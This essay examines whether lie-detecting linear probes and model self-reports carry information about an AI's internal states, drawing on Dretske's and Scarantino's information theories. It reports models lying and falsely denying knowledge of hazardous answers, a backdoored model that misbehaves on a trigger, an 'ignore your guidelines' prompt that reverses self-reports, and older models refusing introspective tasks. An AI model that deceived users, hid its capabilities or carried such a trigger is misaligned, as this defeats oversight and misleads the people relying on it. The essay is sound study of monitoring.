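# Whether probes and self-reports of AI internal states carry information only relative to background conditions

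## Probes, self-reports and the question of what they tell us

Linear probes and self-reports are two ways of learning about the internal states of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes numbers the model computes as it runs and predicts some property, such as whether the model is lying. A self-report is what the model says when asked about itself. People use both the way an engineer uses a pressure gauge. The engineer can rely on the gauge because its reading would change if the pressure did, at least while the pipe to the dial is clear and the spring has not gone slack. It is much less settled whether probe outputs and self-reports depend on internal states in this way or merely tend to occur alongside them. It is also unclear which background conditions would have to hold for them to be reliable.

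### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token position, called the activation. This is a list of numbers, with thousands of entries in a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how each layer uses the current vector to compute an update, then adds that update to the vector. A late activation is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the updates from all the layers up to that point.

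An internal state is a condition of the model while it processes an input. One can describe it as a pattern of activations or by what that pattern represents, if anything, such as that a given statement is false. A probe takes the activations as input, but its users usually want to know what they represent.

The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each entry of h by its weight and adding the results. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = 0.25, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the threshold is 1, the probe fires. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

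To find the weights, researchers run the model on a set of statements, record an activation for each, and label it, say 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. A fitting procedure, often logistic regression, then finds the w and b whose predictions agree best with the labels. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the deceptive answers minus the average activation of the honest ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, includes a probe of this kind among its simple baselines. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that running a trained probe takes only one dot product per response and may catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

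Because the threshold is a separate choice, researchers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on it. This is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is fully reversed.

Fitting a probe also requires knowing which labels are right. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that this is feasible for an artificial domain such as the board game Othello, where researchers know which squares hold black tiles, but much harder in realistic cases. Lying is hard to label because the label depends on what the model believes. Al Zami and colleagues adopt an earlier benchmark's convention that a lie asserts something the model believes to be false, and that the model believes whatever it consistently asserts when not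 under pressure to lie. This sensible rule separates lies from honest mistakes, but it infers belief from behaviour, and a probe fitted to such labels may reproduce the rule's errors.

Barez and colleagues take a probe's high accuracy on unseen examples as evidence that the property can be decoded from the activation, but they warn against concluding more. The probe may rely on another feature that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. The later layers may also never use the information, in which case it is left over from earlier processing and does not affect what the model does next.

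### Self-reports and the training behind them

A self-report is a model's statement about its own internal state, trait or process, such as "I am not certain of this answer", "I tend to take risks" or "I worked it out by carrying the one". Self-reports are easy to obtain, but a model can produce them fluently whether or not it has any access to what it describes.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguishes two requirements for self-reports, accuracy and grounding. A report is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it causally depends on what it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating a phrase it learned in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

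*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) bears on how much of a model's talk about itself comes from training of this sort. It follows statements about consciousness through the training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers published each stage separately. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In one stage of post-training, it learns from example dialogues between a user and an assistant, and in another it learns to favour the kind of answer that people, or a substitute for them, have preferred. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the corpus that stands in for the pretraining text, about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues, and about 4,907 times per billion in the preference data.

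The model's behaviour shifted accordingly between the dialogue stage and the preference stage. When it was asked plainly about consciousness, the share of answers asserting that it was conscious fell from 25.2% to 12.4%, and denials rose from 44.0% to 61.2%. Yet the finished model's answer was easy to reverse. Asked "Are you conscious?", it answered no in 23 of 25 samples, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. Removing the hidden formatting markers that show whose turn it is to speak also reduced first-person references to being an AI from 33.8% of sampled continuations to 5.2%.

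Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation. The people who compare answers during post-training see only text. If the model did have states of the relevant kind, and some denials were false, the procedure would not detect this, and the model would produce denials at the same rate. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of such denials in 115 models, likewise holds that training reward shapes these reports more than any underlying state does, though its argument for this relies on research into sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to tell people what they want to hear.

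This seems right about where the wording comes from but, as Šekrst grants, it does not show that no state contributes. Human talk about feelings is also learned, and independent evidence supports it by showing that it varies with the feelings. The models in the study are also tiny by current standards. In much larger models, Lindsey found that post-training could hide an ability as well as produce a phrase. Some older Claude models tended to refuse introspective exercises, and variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better. Lindsey's main evidence that some reports are grounded comes from concept injection, in which researchers add a known pattern to a model's activations and test whether the model detects it.

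### A state, a reading and a companion

One example can illustrate the problem for both probes and self-reports. Let S be the state "the model represents its own statement as false". Let R be the reading, either a probe firing or the model saying that it is lying. Let C be a condition that often accompanies S, such as a prompt telling the model to play a role.

In a hypothetical test of 200 items, the model answers 100 as an ordinary assistant and tells the truth. In the other 100, a prompt casts it as a conspiracy theorist, and it makes statements that it internally represents as false. The probe fires on all of the second hundred and none of the first, so R matches S on every item.

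This could happen in at least two ways. The pattern that makes up S may push the score over a threshold it would not otherwise have reached. Or the role-play prompt may leave its own mark on the activations, and the probe's weights may be picking up that mark. In that case the probe would have fired on the conspiracy theorist even if he had said something true. The self-report has the same two explanations. The model may say "I am lying" because something in its processing registers the falsehood, or because a confession is a likely thing to write after a prompt about pretending. The results would be the same either way, even with another thousand items of the same two sorts. Only true statements made in character, or false ones made without a role, could distinguish the explanations, because they involve just one of S and C.

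von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran into nearly this situation and built the missing items. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first arrangement the prompt alone predicts which answers are false. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer under the character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe from earlier work fell from an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. In its training data the same true statements had followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest, so the instruction was the only difference between the classes. Another probe, whose training pairs shared a prompt and differed in the answer, barely moved (0.906 to 0.901).

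The contrast is striking, but the second arrangement changes more than one thing. A true answer from a flat-earther is also improbable and disobedient, and von Klinski and colleagues suspect that some probes track those features. A harder problem is deciding when S is present. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users receive the same falsehood whatever led the model to produce it. But if a model in character takes on the character's beliefs, S was absent from many of these items, and a low score against the labels need not mean that the probe was wrong about S.

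The background condition can be something other than a prompt. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues use, Llama denies knowing the answer to hazardous questions that it can answer, and 125 of its 139 lies are denials of knowledge. A rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, reaches an AUROC of 0.916. To control for wording, they compare 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

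### Two questions and four backgrounds

The example raises two separate questions. The first is whether R depends on S, so that the reading would have been different if the state had been different. A natural way to find out is to intervene by setting S from outside and observing R. The second is whether, if R does depend on S, anyone can say so without mentioning a background. Whether the reading would have been different may depend on what is held fixed, such as the prompt or the layer being probed. Co-occurrence is also relative to a background, because R and S occur together at a given rate only over some collection of cases.

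What people hold fixed when they credit a reading with information falls into four kinds:

- Receiver's knowledge: what the user of the reading already knows about the possibilities at the source.
- Channel conditions: the philosopher Fred Dretske's term for stable conditions whose possible variation one ignores in reckoning what a signal carries.
- Reference class: the population of cases over which one takes the probabilities linking reading and state.
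- Normal conditions: the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term for the conditions that explain how a mechanism performed its function when it was selected.

### Taking a reading somewhere new

The distinction between S and C may never matter to a user who stays with the same model and the same sort of prompt. If C always comes with S, a detector of C is enough. Barez and colleagues defend probes for monitoring on roughly these grounds. A good example in their favour is a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built from the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to a simple question. They used it on a model that had been trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although its training data included neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour.

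People usually want to use probe readings in cases they have not yet checked, though. When von Klinski and colleagues tried a probe built by the same recipe on statements Llama made in character, it scored 0.549. This does not refute the first result, because the target was different, but a user would have had no reason to expect it from the first result alone.

If a probe tracks C, a user can expect two kinds of error in new settings: false positives where C is present without S, and false negatives where S is present without C. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports many false positives when a model was being openly sarcastic, speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating someone else's deceptive line. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the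 choice of instructions used in training the probe.

A probe can rank lies correctly and still miss them at a given threshold. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe on Llama's denials of knowledge. It ranked the denials well at the model's middle layer, but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

Self-reports have the same problem, and in some uses the stakes are higher. Šekrst notes that Anthropic has committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording its preferences. Each model has its own post-training, so a finding that an earlier model's reports were grounded would help with the next one only if whatever grounded them was still present. Barez and colleagues consider self-report alone insufficient for claims of absence, such as a model's assurance that it has no hidden objective.

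## Dretske's definition of information and the conditions it holds fixed

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske made the best-known attempt to define what it takes for a signal to carry information. He wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information, so his account of information could not presuppose someone who understands it. He borrowed from communication theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon published in 1948 for measuring how much of a message gets from a source to a receiver. In this theory, a fair die coming up three generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, because it reduces six equally likely possibilities to one.

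Shannon's theory measures amounts of information, usually averaged over everything a source might send, but someone reading a probe's score wants to know whether a particular answer was a lie. Dretske (1983) remarks in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that content of this kind can't be averaged. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

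### The definition

The definition concerns a signal r, an object s, a property F, and k, which stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The signal carries the information that s is F if and only if both of these hold:

P(s is F | r and k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

The vertical bar means "given". The signal and the receiver's knowledge together make it certain that s is F, but the receiver's knowledge alone does not. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if the probability that there is fuel, given the reading, is 1. For a lie-detecting probe, r is the probe's firing, s is the model's statement, and F is the property a statement has when the model represents it as false.

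The second line rules out learning what one already knows. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, a doctoral thesis on Dretske's theory, shows why the definition needs it with an example. A player spies through a keyhole and sees someone put a peanut under the fourth of several shells. She then comes in and sees that the first shell is empty. For her, the probability that the peanut is under shell 4 was already 1 and stays 1 whatever happens. Without the second line, the empty shell would carry the information that the peanut is under shell 4, and so would any unrelated event.

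The definition also requires information to be true. A signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F, so Dretske's usage leaves no room for false information. If a lie-detection probe fires on an honest answer, it carries no information that the model lied.

### Why the probability must be 1

A lower bar, say 0.9, would let many more signals qualify. Dretske gives three reasons for refusing it.

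A probability threshold below 1 creates a problem with conjunctions. Suppose the threshold for carrying information is 0.9, and a probe's firing makes it 0.91 probable that the model represents its statement as false and 0.91 probable that the model is following an instruction to deceive. The firing then carries each piece of information separately. But if the two are independent given the firing, their joint probability is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so the firing does not carry the information that both are true.

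The same arithmetic applies to chains of signals. Dretske accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Suppose that an alert on a screen makes it 0.91 probable that the model's activations contain a certain pattern, and the pattern makes it 0.91 probable that the model represents its statement as false. Given the alert, the probability that the model represents its statement as false may be only about 0.83. If 0.91 were enough for carrying information and 0.83 were not, the principle would fail, because each link would carry information but the alert would not carry the information that the model represents its statement as false.

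The remaining reason is that information is tied to knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking cannot know that it is red. Dretske sees no reason to say that this person has the information that it is red, and he sees no probability between 0.94 and 1 at which that would change.

In *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske, Suppes is not persuaded by the first two arguments. He argues that an inference from several uncertain premises ought to be less certain than any one of them, and that information passed from person to person does decay, as people expect and plan for. Suppes seems right. The arithmetic shows that a lower threshold would not behave like certainty, which is hardly a defect in an account of uncertain signals. The argument from knowledge is stronger, but it matters only to those who want knowledge from a signal,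 and a safety team deciding which transcripts to read first could find a probability of 0.94 very useful.

### The shell game

Dretske's own illustration of k, which Chater quotes from the 1981 book, also uses a peanut and four shells. A player has lifted shells 1 and 2 and found them empty when a friend arrives. The player does not tell the friend about those shells, and together they lift shell 3, which is also empty.

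Seeing the empty shell reduces two equally likely possibilities to one for the player, which is 1 bit of information, and she now knows that the peanut is under shell 4. For her friend, it reduces four possibilities to three, which is log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and he would need 2 bits to locate the peanut. Under Dretske's definition, the same empty shell carried the information that the peanut is under shell 4 only for the player, because it raised the probability of shell 4 from 1/2 to 1 for her but from 1/4 to 1/3 for him.

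A probe's users can differ in the same way. In the hypothetical test described earlier, suppose one user can see the prompts and knows that only the statements under a role-play prompt are false. She already knows which statements are false, so the probe's firing gives her no information about falsehood. A colleague who sees only the scores may learn from the same firing that a statement is false.

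### Two rooms at the same temperature

Dretske's definition mentions only probabilities, but he requires a probability of 1 to rest on a lawful regularity rather than on how often two things happen to go together. One sign of such a regularity is that it supports claims about what would have happened if things had been different. In his example, two rooms are both at 72°F, and one of them contains a thermometer. The thermometer carries information about the room it is in, because it would not read 72 unless that room were at 72. It carries none about the other room, which could have been freezing without changing the reading.

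*Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog essay from The Informational Turn, illustrates the same point with a clock whose battery dies at 6:30 in the evening. Someone who looks at it at 6:30 the next day reads the correct time. But the clock shows 6:30 during all 1,440 minutes of the day, so the probability that it is 6:30, given the reading, is only 1 in 1,440.

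However, someone who already knew that the two rooms were equally warm could work out the second room's temperature from the thermometer in the first. With that fact in k, both lines of the definition appear to hold. Dretske considers a similar case, in which two unconnected telephones always happen to ring together. He grants that anyone who knew of the coincidence could predict one ring from the other, but insists that the two remain independent, and doubts that anyone could know the coincidence will last.

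In the 200-item test, a probe that detected only role-play would let the test's designer work out that a statement was false, but only because her background knowledge, k, includes how she paired role-play with false statements.

### Channel conditions

Dretske uses the example of a measuring instrument with a pointer and a spring to discuss how even a good instrument could mislead. The pointer's position carries information about the quantity being measured, and an engineer would call the connection between them noiseless. Yet the spring could weaken or break, the resistance of the leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If every such possibility counted, the probability that the quantity has the indicated value, given the pointer's position, would never reach 1, and no instrument would carry information.

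Dretske replies that nobody calculates this way. To work out how two things vary together, we have to treat other conditions, which he calls the channel conditions, as stable, and so we give their possible variation a probability of 0. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty, which is true as long as nobody counts the dust and air inside.

Probes and self-reports also have channel conditions. The system prompt in the table below consists of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

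| Indicator | Channel condition | A change that could upset the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weights | Further training alters the model, and the probe's old direction no longer marks the same property |
| Probe | Layer | The user takes activations from a different layer than the one used to fit the probe |
| Probe | Token position | The user scores the last token of an answer, after fitting the probe on averages over whole answers |
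| Probe | Prompt format | A developer adds instructions or drops the markers that show whose turn it is to speak |
| Probe | Kind of input | Users move from factual questions to fiction, sarcasm or translation |
| Self-report | Question wording | The questioner asks for a plain answer that ignores any guidelines |
| Self-report | System prompt | The developer tells the model to speak as a character |
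| Self-report | Post-training | The next version of the model learns a different way of talking about itself |

These conditions differ in how stable they are. Nobody changes the layer by accident, and the weights stay fixed until someone retrains the model, but prompts and kinds of input change from one query to the next. Scarantino draws a similar distinction in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, using another of Dretske's examples, the doorbell. One may take for granted that the wires are sound and that no demon is pressing the button. But children do ring doorbells and run away, so a ring does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door. Role-play prompts are more like the children than the demon, and the developer of a public service cannot rule them out by calling their absence a channel condition.

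Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske's definition implies something close to the claim that a reading can confirm that its own channel is in order, and counts this against the definition. Applied to a probe, the argument is that if the firing makes it certain that the model represents its statement as false, it also makes certain whatever follows from that, including that this is not a false alarm set off by a role-play prompt on a statement the model takes to be true. If a false alarm had some chance of occurring beforehand, both parts of the definition are met, and the firing carries the information that no false alarm has occurred, even though the probe would also have fired in a false alarm.

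One solution is to give false alarms a probability of 0 from the start, so that the firing carries no information about them. Jäger doubts that Dretske can do this for the possibilities that philosophical sceptics raise, since Dretske concedes that nobody is entitled to be certain that those are false. A probe's user has the more ordinary problem of finding out how probable a false alarm is, and the probe's own firing doesn't help with that.

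### The argument for relativity

These examples suggest a general argument:

1. A reading carries information about a state only if some conditional probability or counterfactual connects the two.
2. Conditional probabilities and counterfactuals have definite values only given a background.
3. Nothing in the reading or the state selects one background.

Therefore a reading carries information about a state only relative to a background.

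The first premise is the least controversial. Anyone who rejects it on the grounds that co-occurrence is enough to carry information would have to accept that the thermometer carries information about every room that happens to be at 72°F.

Chater illustrates the second part of the premise with a voltmeter that works 95% of the time. The probability that a reading is correct is 0.95 over all its readings, but 1 over the readings it gives while working. Both figures are right, so whether a reading carries information about the voltage depends on which readings are counted. Counterfactuals seem to work the same way, since whether the needle would have moved depends on whether we assume the battery is still connected. The philosophers Cohen and Meskin, who define information by a counterfactual alone, would contest this part of the premise.

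The third premise needs the most defence. Chater begins by contrasting information with physical properties. A coin has the same mass whether a physicist treats it as a point or as a disc, but the number of bits that a toss generates depends on whether one counts only heads and tails or also where the coin lands. He rejects the idea that there is "one true" set of possibilities that would settle every such question, but admits that he has no direct refutation and relies on the problems that the idea causes elsewhere in Dretske's theory.

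Dretske's later *Epistemology and Information* may provide better support. In its example, eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo naming the loser. If the memo always named the actual loser, it would carry 3 bits, since log₂ 8 = 3. But the group has agreed to protect Barbara, who is in delicate health, by writing "Herman" if she loses. A memo that names Herman therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and one memo in four names him, so the average information transmitted drops to 2.75 bits. One day Nancy loses, and the memo says "Nancy". Does it carry the information that Nancy lost?

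The answer depends on which possibilities one counts, even though the draw and the memo stay the same. If one counts only the memos that would make the employer believe it was Nancy, the connection is perfect and the answer is yes. If one counts all the memos he would have trusted, the channel carries less than 3 bits and the answer is arguably no. A sceptic might count every misreading anyone could imagine, and then no memo carries information about anything. Dretske calls this a choice point and declines to choose.

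In his other example, which is closer to a probe, a meter measures a quantity Q reliably below 100 and erratically above it, and its users do not know about the fault. It reads 84, and Q is 84. The meter would not have read 84 if Q were different, but the users would have believed a reading of 104 just as readily. A probe that is reliable on ordinary prompts and erratic on role-play puts its users in the same position whenever they check an ordinary prompt. Whether they get information depends on whether the channel covers only the prompts where the probe works or all the prompts where they would trust it. Users who learn of the fault can ignore the bad range, which in effect gives them a different and better channel.

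I take the third premise to mean only that the reading and the state do not select a background. An indicator's purpose might still select one, and Dretske pursues that idea in his later theory of function.

### Relative without being subjective

Information can be relative in this way and still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are matters of fact. Likewise, in the shell game, it is a fact that the third empty shell settles the question given the first two, and that it does not settle it alone.

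Dretske describes information as "something that was in this world before we got here", and treats k, what the receiver already knows, as a minor concession to the way people talk. On his account, information requires lawful regularities but not conscious beings. He admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition. He thinks our concept of knowledge contains the same element, so he does not see it as an objection to explaining knowledge in terms of information.

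Dretske assumes that probabilities are features of the world, such as long-run frequencies or physical tendencies. He notes that the formulas would work equally well with degrees of belief, but whether a reading carried information would then depend on who was judging, which he would consider a change for the worse. For a reading to carry information, the channel conditions have to hold, but nobody has to know that they do. A person can see that a wall is blue in normal light without having checked the light. By the same reasoning, a probe could give its user information about a model's state even if she had never tested the prompt format. She would be lucky, however, and a format that spoiled the reading might look no different to her.

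### The circularity objection

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information, but he defines information partly in terms of what the receiver knows. This looks circular, and Scarantino calls this a standard complaint.

Dretske answers that one can eliminate k by applying the definition repeatedly. In his chess example, a signal carries the information that his opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If he already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have reached, the signal also carries the information that the knight is on the remaining one. He learned where those pieces were from earlier signals, such as the sight of the board, and the definition applies to those signals with a smaller k. Repeating this step should eventually lead to signals that carry information without any prior knowledge.

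Scarantino knows of no one who has worked this out in detail. The shell game shows roughly how it might work. The Informational Turn proposes treating the lifting of several shells as a single signal spread over time. Finding shells 1, 2 and 3 empty then carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4, without any reference to what the player knows.

Some background conditions still remain. There has to be a peanut, it has to be under one of these four shells, and nobody can have palmed it. If the player knows these things, then knowledge has not yet been fully eliminated from the definition. If they are simply facts about the set-up, the definition is no longer circular, but the information is still relative to them. Chater reaches a similar position by removing k from the definition altogether. On his view, a receiver's knowledge only guides the choice of which possibilities to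 consider and how probable to make them. Either repair would answer the charge of circularity without changing the second premise.

### The stringency objection

The requirement of certainty is harder to defend. Suppes discusses a reviewer's example in which a Geiger counter's click carries the information that a particle was emitted because the probability of an emission, given the click, is 1. He objects that no real counter is like this. Experimenters expect some false alarms and misses, and it would be absurd to tell them their experiments conveyed no information.

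Suppes is equally critical of Dretske's claim that a boiler attendant who consults the pressure gauge knows the pressure. He answers that the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads. Scientists have developed a theory of measurement error since the eighteenth century because small errors persist however carefully one removes their causes.

Dretske can answer some of these objections by appealing to channel conditions, which cover cases such as broken springs. He also allows for tolerances, so a gauge might carry the information that the pressure lies within a certain range. Channel conditions do not account for errors that occur while the instrument is working normally, or for the children at Scarantino's doorbell.

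This objection clearly applies to probes. Even a probe with a high AUROC usually gives some honest answers higher scores than some lies. A user could raise the threshold until no honest answer could reach it, but few lies might reach it either. The probe that Al Zami and colleagues tested on denials of knowledge missed all of them even at a less strict threshold.

Dretske recognized that a signal can reduce uncertainty about a source without carrying the information that the source is in a particular state. In a passage that Chater quotes from the 1981 book, a source has four equally likely states, A to D, and is in fact in state B. A signal raises the probability of B to 0.80 and lowers the others to 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. This reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1, so the signal carries roughly 1 bit of information. But it does not carry the information that the source is in B, or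 even that it is in B or C, because neither claim has a probability of 1. Dretske suggests that the signal carries the information that the source is probably in B, though he is not sure it makes sense to talk this way. Chater points out that "probably B" is not one of the states the source can be in.

A typical probe can show little more than that a model is probably lying, so an account of probes has to allow for information that falls short of certainty. Scarantino drops Dretske's requirement of certainty and holds that a signal carries information about a state whenever it changes the state's probability relative to background data.

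## Partial information: base rates, reference classes and the decoder

Scarantino, in the theory he published in 2015, separates two things that Dretske's definition ran together: how much a signal changes the probability of a state, and how high the probability ends up. What he calls incremental information concerns only the change. A signal r carries it about a state s, relative to background data d, if and only if

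p(s | r and d) ≠ p(s | d)

The information is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes the state less probable. The degree of overall support is p(s | r and d), which is how probable the state is after the signal is received. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the same distinction in 1950. He noticed that people say evidence "confirms" a hypothesis both when it leaves the hypothesis probable and when it only makes the hypothesis more probable than before.

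Like Dretske's k, the background data help determine what information a signal carries, but nobody has to know them. They can even affect whether the information is positive or negative. Scarantino borrows an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in which we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that are not crows. The first world has 100 crows, all black. The second has 1,000 black crows and one white one. Black crows are about ten times as common in the second world, so seeing one is evidence that we live there, and therefore evidence against the claim that all crows are black.

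Dretske held that a signal can carry only true information. On Scarantino's theory, a vervet monkey's eagle call carries information about an eagle even if there is no eagle, because the call made one more probable. A probe's false alarm would likewise carry positive information that the model lied. Millikan objects to this sort of result and holds that a fever is a natural sign of measles only in a patient who has measles. Scarantino replies with the example of a patient who, before the fever, had a 0.1 chance each of measles, flu and dengue. The fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99 and of flu to only 0.1001, and lowers that of dengue to 0.0001. If the patient turns out to have dengue, Millikan's account, as Scarantino reads it, makes the fever a sign of dengue, although it made dengue a thousand times less likely. She could add that the correlation must be positive, but then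 a flu patient's fever would be a sign of flu and not of measles, which no doctor could have learned from the fever.

Scarantino also drops the requirement that a law, or any reason at all, explain the correlation. Suppose every coin in a man's pocket happens to be silver, and this is among the background data. The fact that a coin came from his pocket then carries the information that it is silver, even though putting a copper coin in the pocket would not turn it silver. By the same standard, a probe that detects only role-play carries information about falsehood in the 200-item test. Scarantino answers that accidental correlations are unreliable guides to new cases, and that reliability is a separate question. That distinction is fair, but it means a reading can carry information in his sense without depending on the state at all.

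### One reading and the average over readings

To measure incremental information, Scarantino uses a quantity from communication theory, here with the background data left unwritten:

log₂ [p(s | r) / p(s)]

A signal that doubles the probability of a state carries 1 bit about it, one that halves the probability carries −1 bit, and one that leaves it unchanged carries 0 bits. Šekrst's worry about trained denials can be stated in these terms. If a model would deny being conscious equally often whether or not it was, its denial carries 0 bits about whether it is conscious, however firmly it is worded.

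Scarantino's measure also fixes a flaw in Dretske's formula. In Dretske's four-state example, a signal raised the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.80, and his formula gave about 1 bit of information about B. But the formula gives the same 1 bit about A, which became less likely, because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains over all four states, whichever state one asks about. Scarantino's measure gives 1.68 bits about B and −1.84 about A. He would report these figures together with the final probabilities, 0.80 and 0.07, because one can't work out the final probability from the change alone.

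Mutual information is the average of this measure over all combinations of state and reading, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs:

I(S; R) = Σ p(s, r) log₂ [p(s | r) / p(s)]

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the state before the reading minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is a property of the source, indicator and population together. A single reading can carry far more information than the average, or a negative amount if it makes the true state seem less likely, but the average is never negative.

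### The same probe at two base rates

Suppose that a probe fires on 95% of the statements that a model represents as false (state S) and on 1% of the rest. How much does one firing tell its user? That depends on how common S is. If b is the base rate, the proportion of statements with S, then

p(S | R) = 0.95b / [0.95b + 0.01(1 − b)]

At a base rate of 50%, the probability of S given the firing is 0.475/0.480, or 0.990. The firing raises the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.990, a gain of log₂(1.98), or 0.98 bits. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probability of S given the firing is 0.00095/0.01094, or 0.087. The firing raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.087, a gain of log₂(86.8), or 6.4 bits.

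Calculating the mutual information requires counting the cases where the probe does not fire. The table includes these cases for 100,000 statements at each base rate. The bits in each row are information about the state that actually held, either S or its absence.

| Outcome | Statements at 50% | Bits at 50% | Statements at 0.1% | Bits at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, probe fires | 47,500 | 0.98 | 95 | 6.44 |
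| S, probe silent | 2,500 | −3.38 | 5 | −4.31 |
| No S, probe fires | 500 | −5.58 | 999 | −0.13 |
| No S, probe silent | 49,500 | 0.93 | 98,901 | 0.001 |
| Average | | 0.82 | | 0.006 |

The probe is the same in both halves of the table, but its firing carries more than six times as many bits at the lower base rate, even though S is still much less probable there after the firing. The probe is 95 times as likely to fire when S is present as when it is absent, so a firing multiplies the odds of S by 95. Odds of 1 to 1 become 95 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 95 to 999, which is still worse than 1 to 10. At the higher base rate, S already has a probability of one half, which a signal can at most double, so the firing can carry no more than 1 bit. At the lower base rate, the firing makes S 87 times as probable, though its probability is still small.

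The average falls for a different reason. At a base rate of 0.1%, a user who always guessed "no lie" would be right 999 times in 1,000, so there is very little uncertainty to remove, only 0.011 bits per statement. The probe removes about half of that. For nearly all statements it doesn't flag a lie, which the user already had good reason to expect.

Some of this is due to the choice of measure. Scarantino adopts the logarithm of the ratio only provisionally, as one of several measures that Bayesians favour. Using the factor of 95 instead gives log₂ 95, or 6.57 bits, at both base rates. That figure describes the probe well, but a user still needs the base rate to convert it to a probability. The same is true of an AUROC, which does not depend on how rare lies are.

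Which number matters depends on how the flags are used. At the lower base rate, a team that read only the flagged transcripts would read 1,094 instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 lies, so the flags are very useful for choosing what to read. If the team treated each flag as proof of a lie, it would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

### Which cases to count

The rates of 95% and 1% assumed in the example are also rates over some collection of statements. Suppose that 2,040 of the 100,000 statements at the lower base rate came from role-play prompts, and that most of the false alarms were among those statements.

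| Statements | With S | Without S | Flags with S | Flags without S | p(S given a flag) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 60 | 97,900 | 57 | 199 | 0.22 | 8.5 |
| Role-play prompts | 40 | 2,000 | 38 | 800 | 0.045 | 1.2 |
| All prompts | 100 | 99,900 | 95 | 999 | 0.087 | 6.4 |

Suppose the probe flags a statement the model made while playing a medieval physician. The probability that it is a lie is 0.087 if one counts it among all the statements and 0.045 if one counts it among the role-play statements. Both frequencies are correct. A user might narrow the class further, to statements by medieval physicians or by medieval physicians asked about fevers, and get other answers until the class had only one member and no useful frequency. This is the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing in the case itself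 identifies the right one.

Millikan raised the problem for theories that define information by correlation. Her example, which Scarantino retells, is a bacterium that steers by tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, swimming north along the earth's magnetic field takes such bacteria down towards water with less oxygen, while in the southern hemisphere the water with less oxygen lies to the south. On such theories, whether the northward pull of one bacterium's magnets carries the information that there is less oxygen to the north depends on the domain in which the correlation is measured. The correlation is strong among northern bacteria in northern waters, but different across all the world's oceans. One could also measure it within an arbitrary region, such as a Star of David of 2,343 square miles centred on the bacterium. Her target was a definition by the philosopher Nicholas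 Shea, which requires a correlation within "some" domain. Since the definition does not specify which domain, she concludes that it picks out nothing definite.

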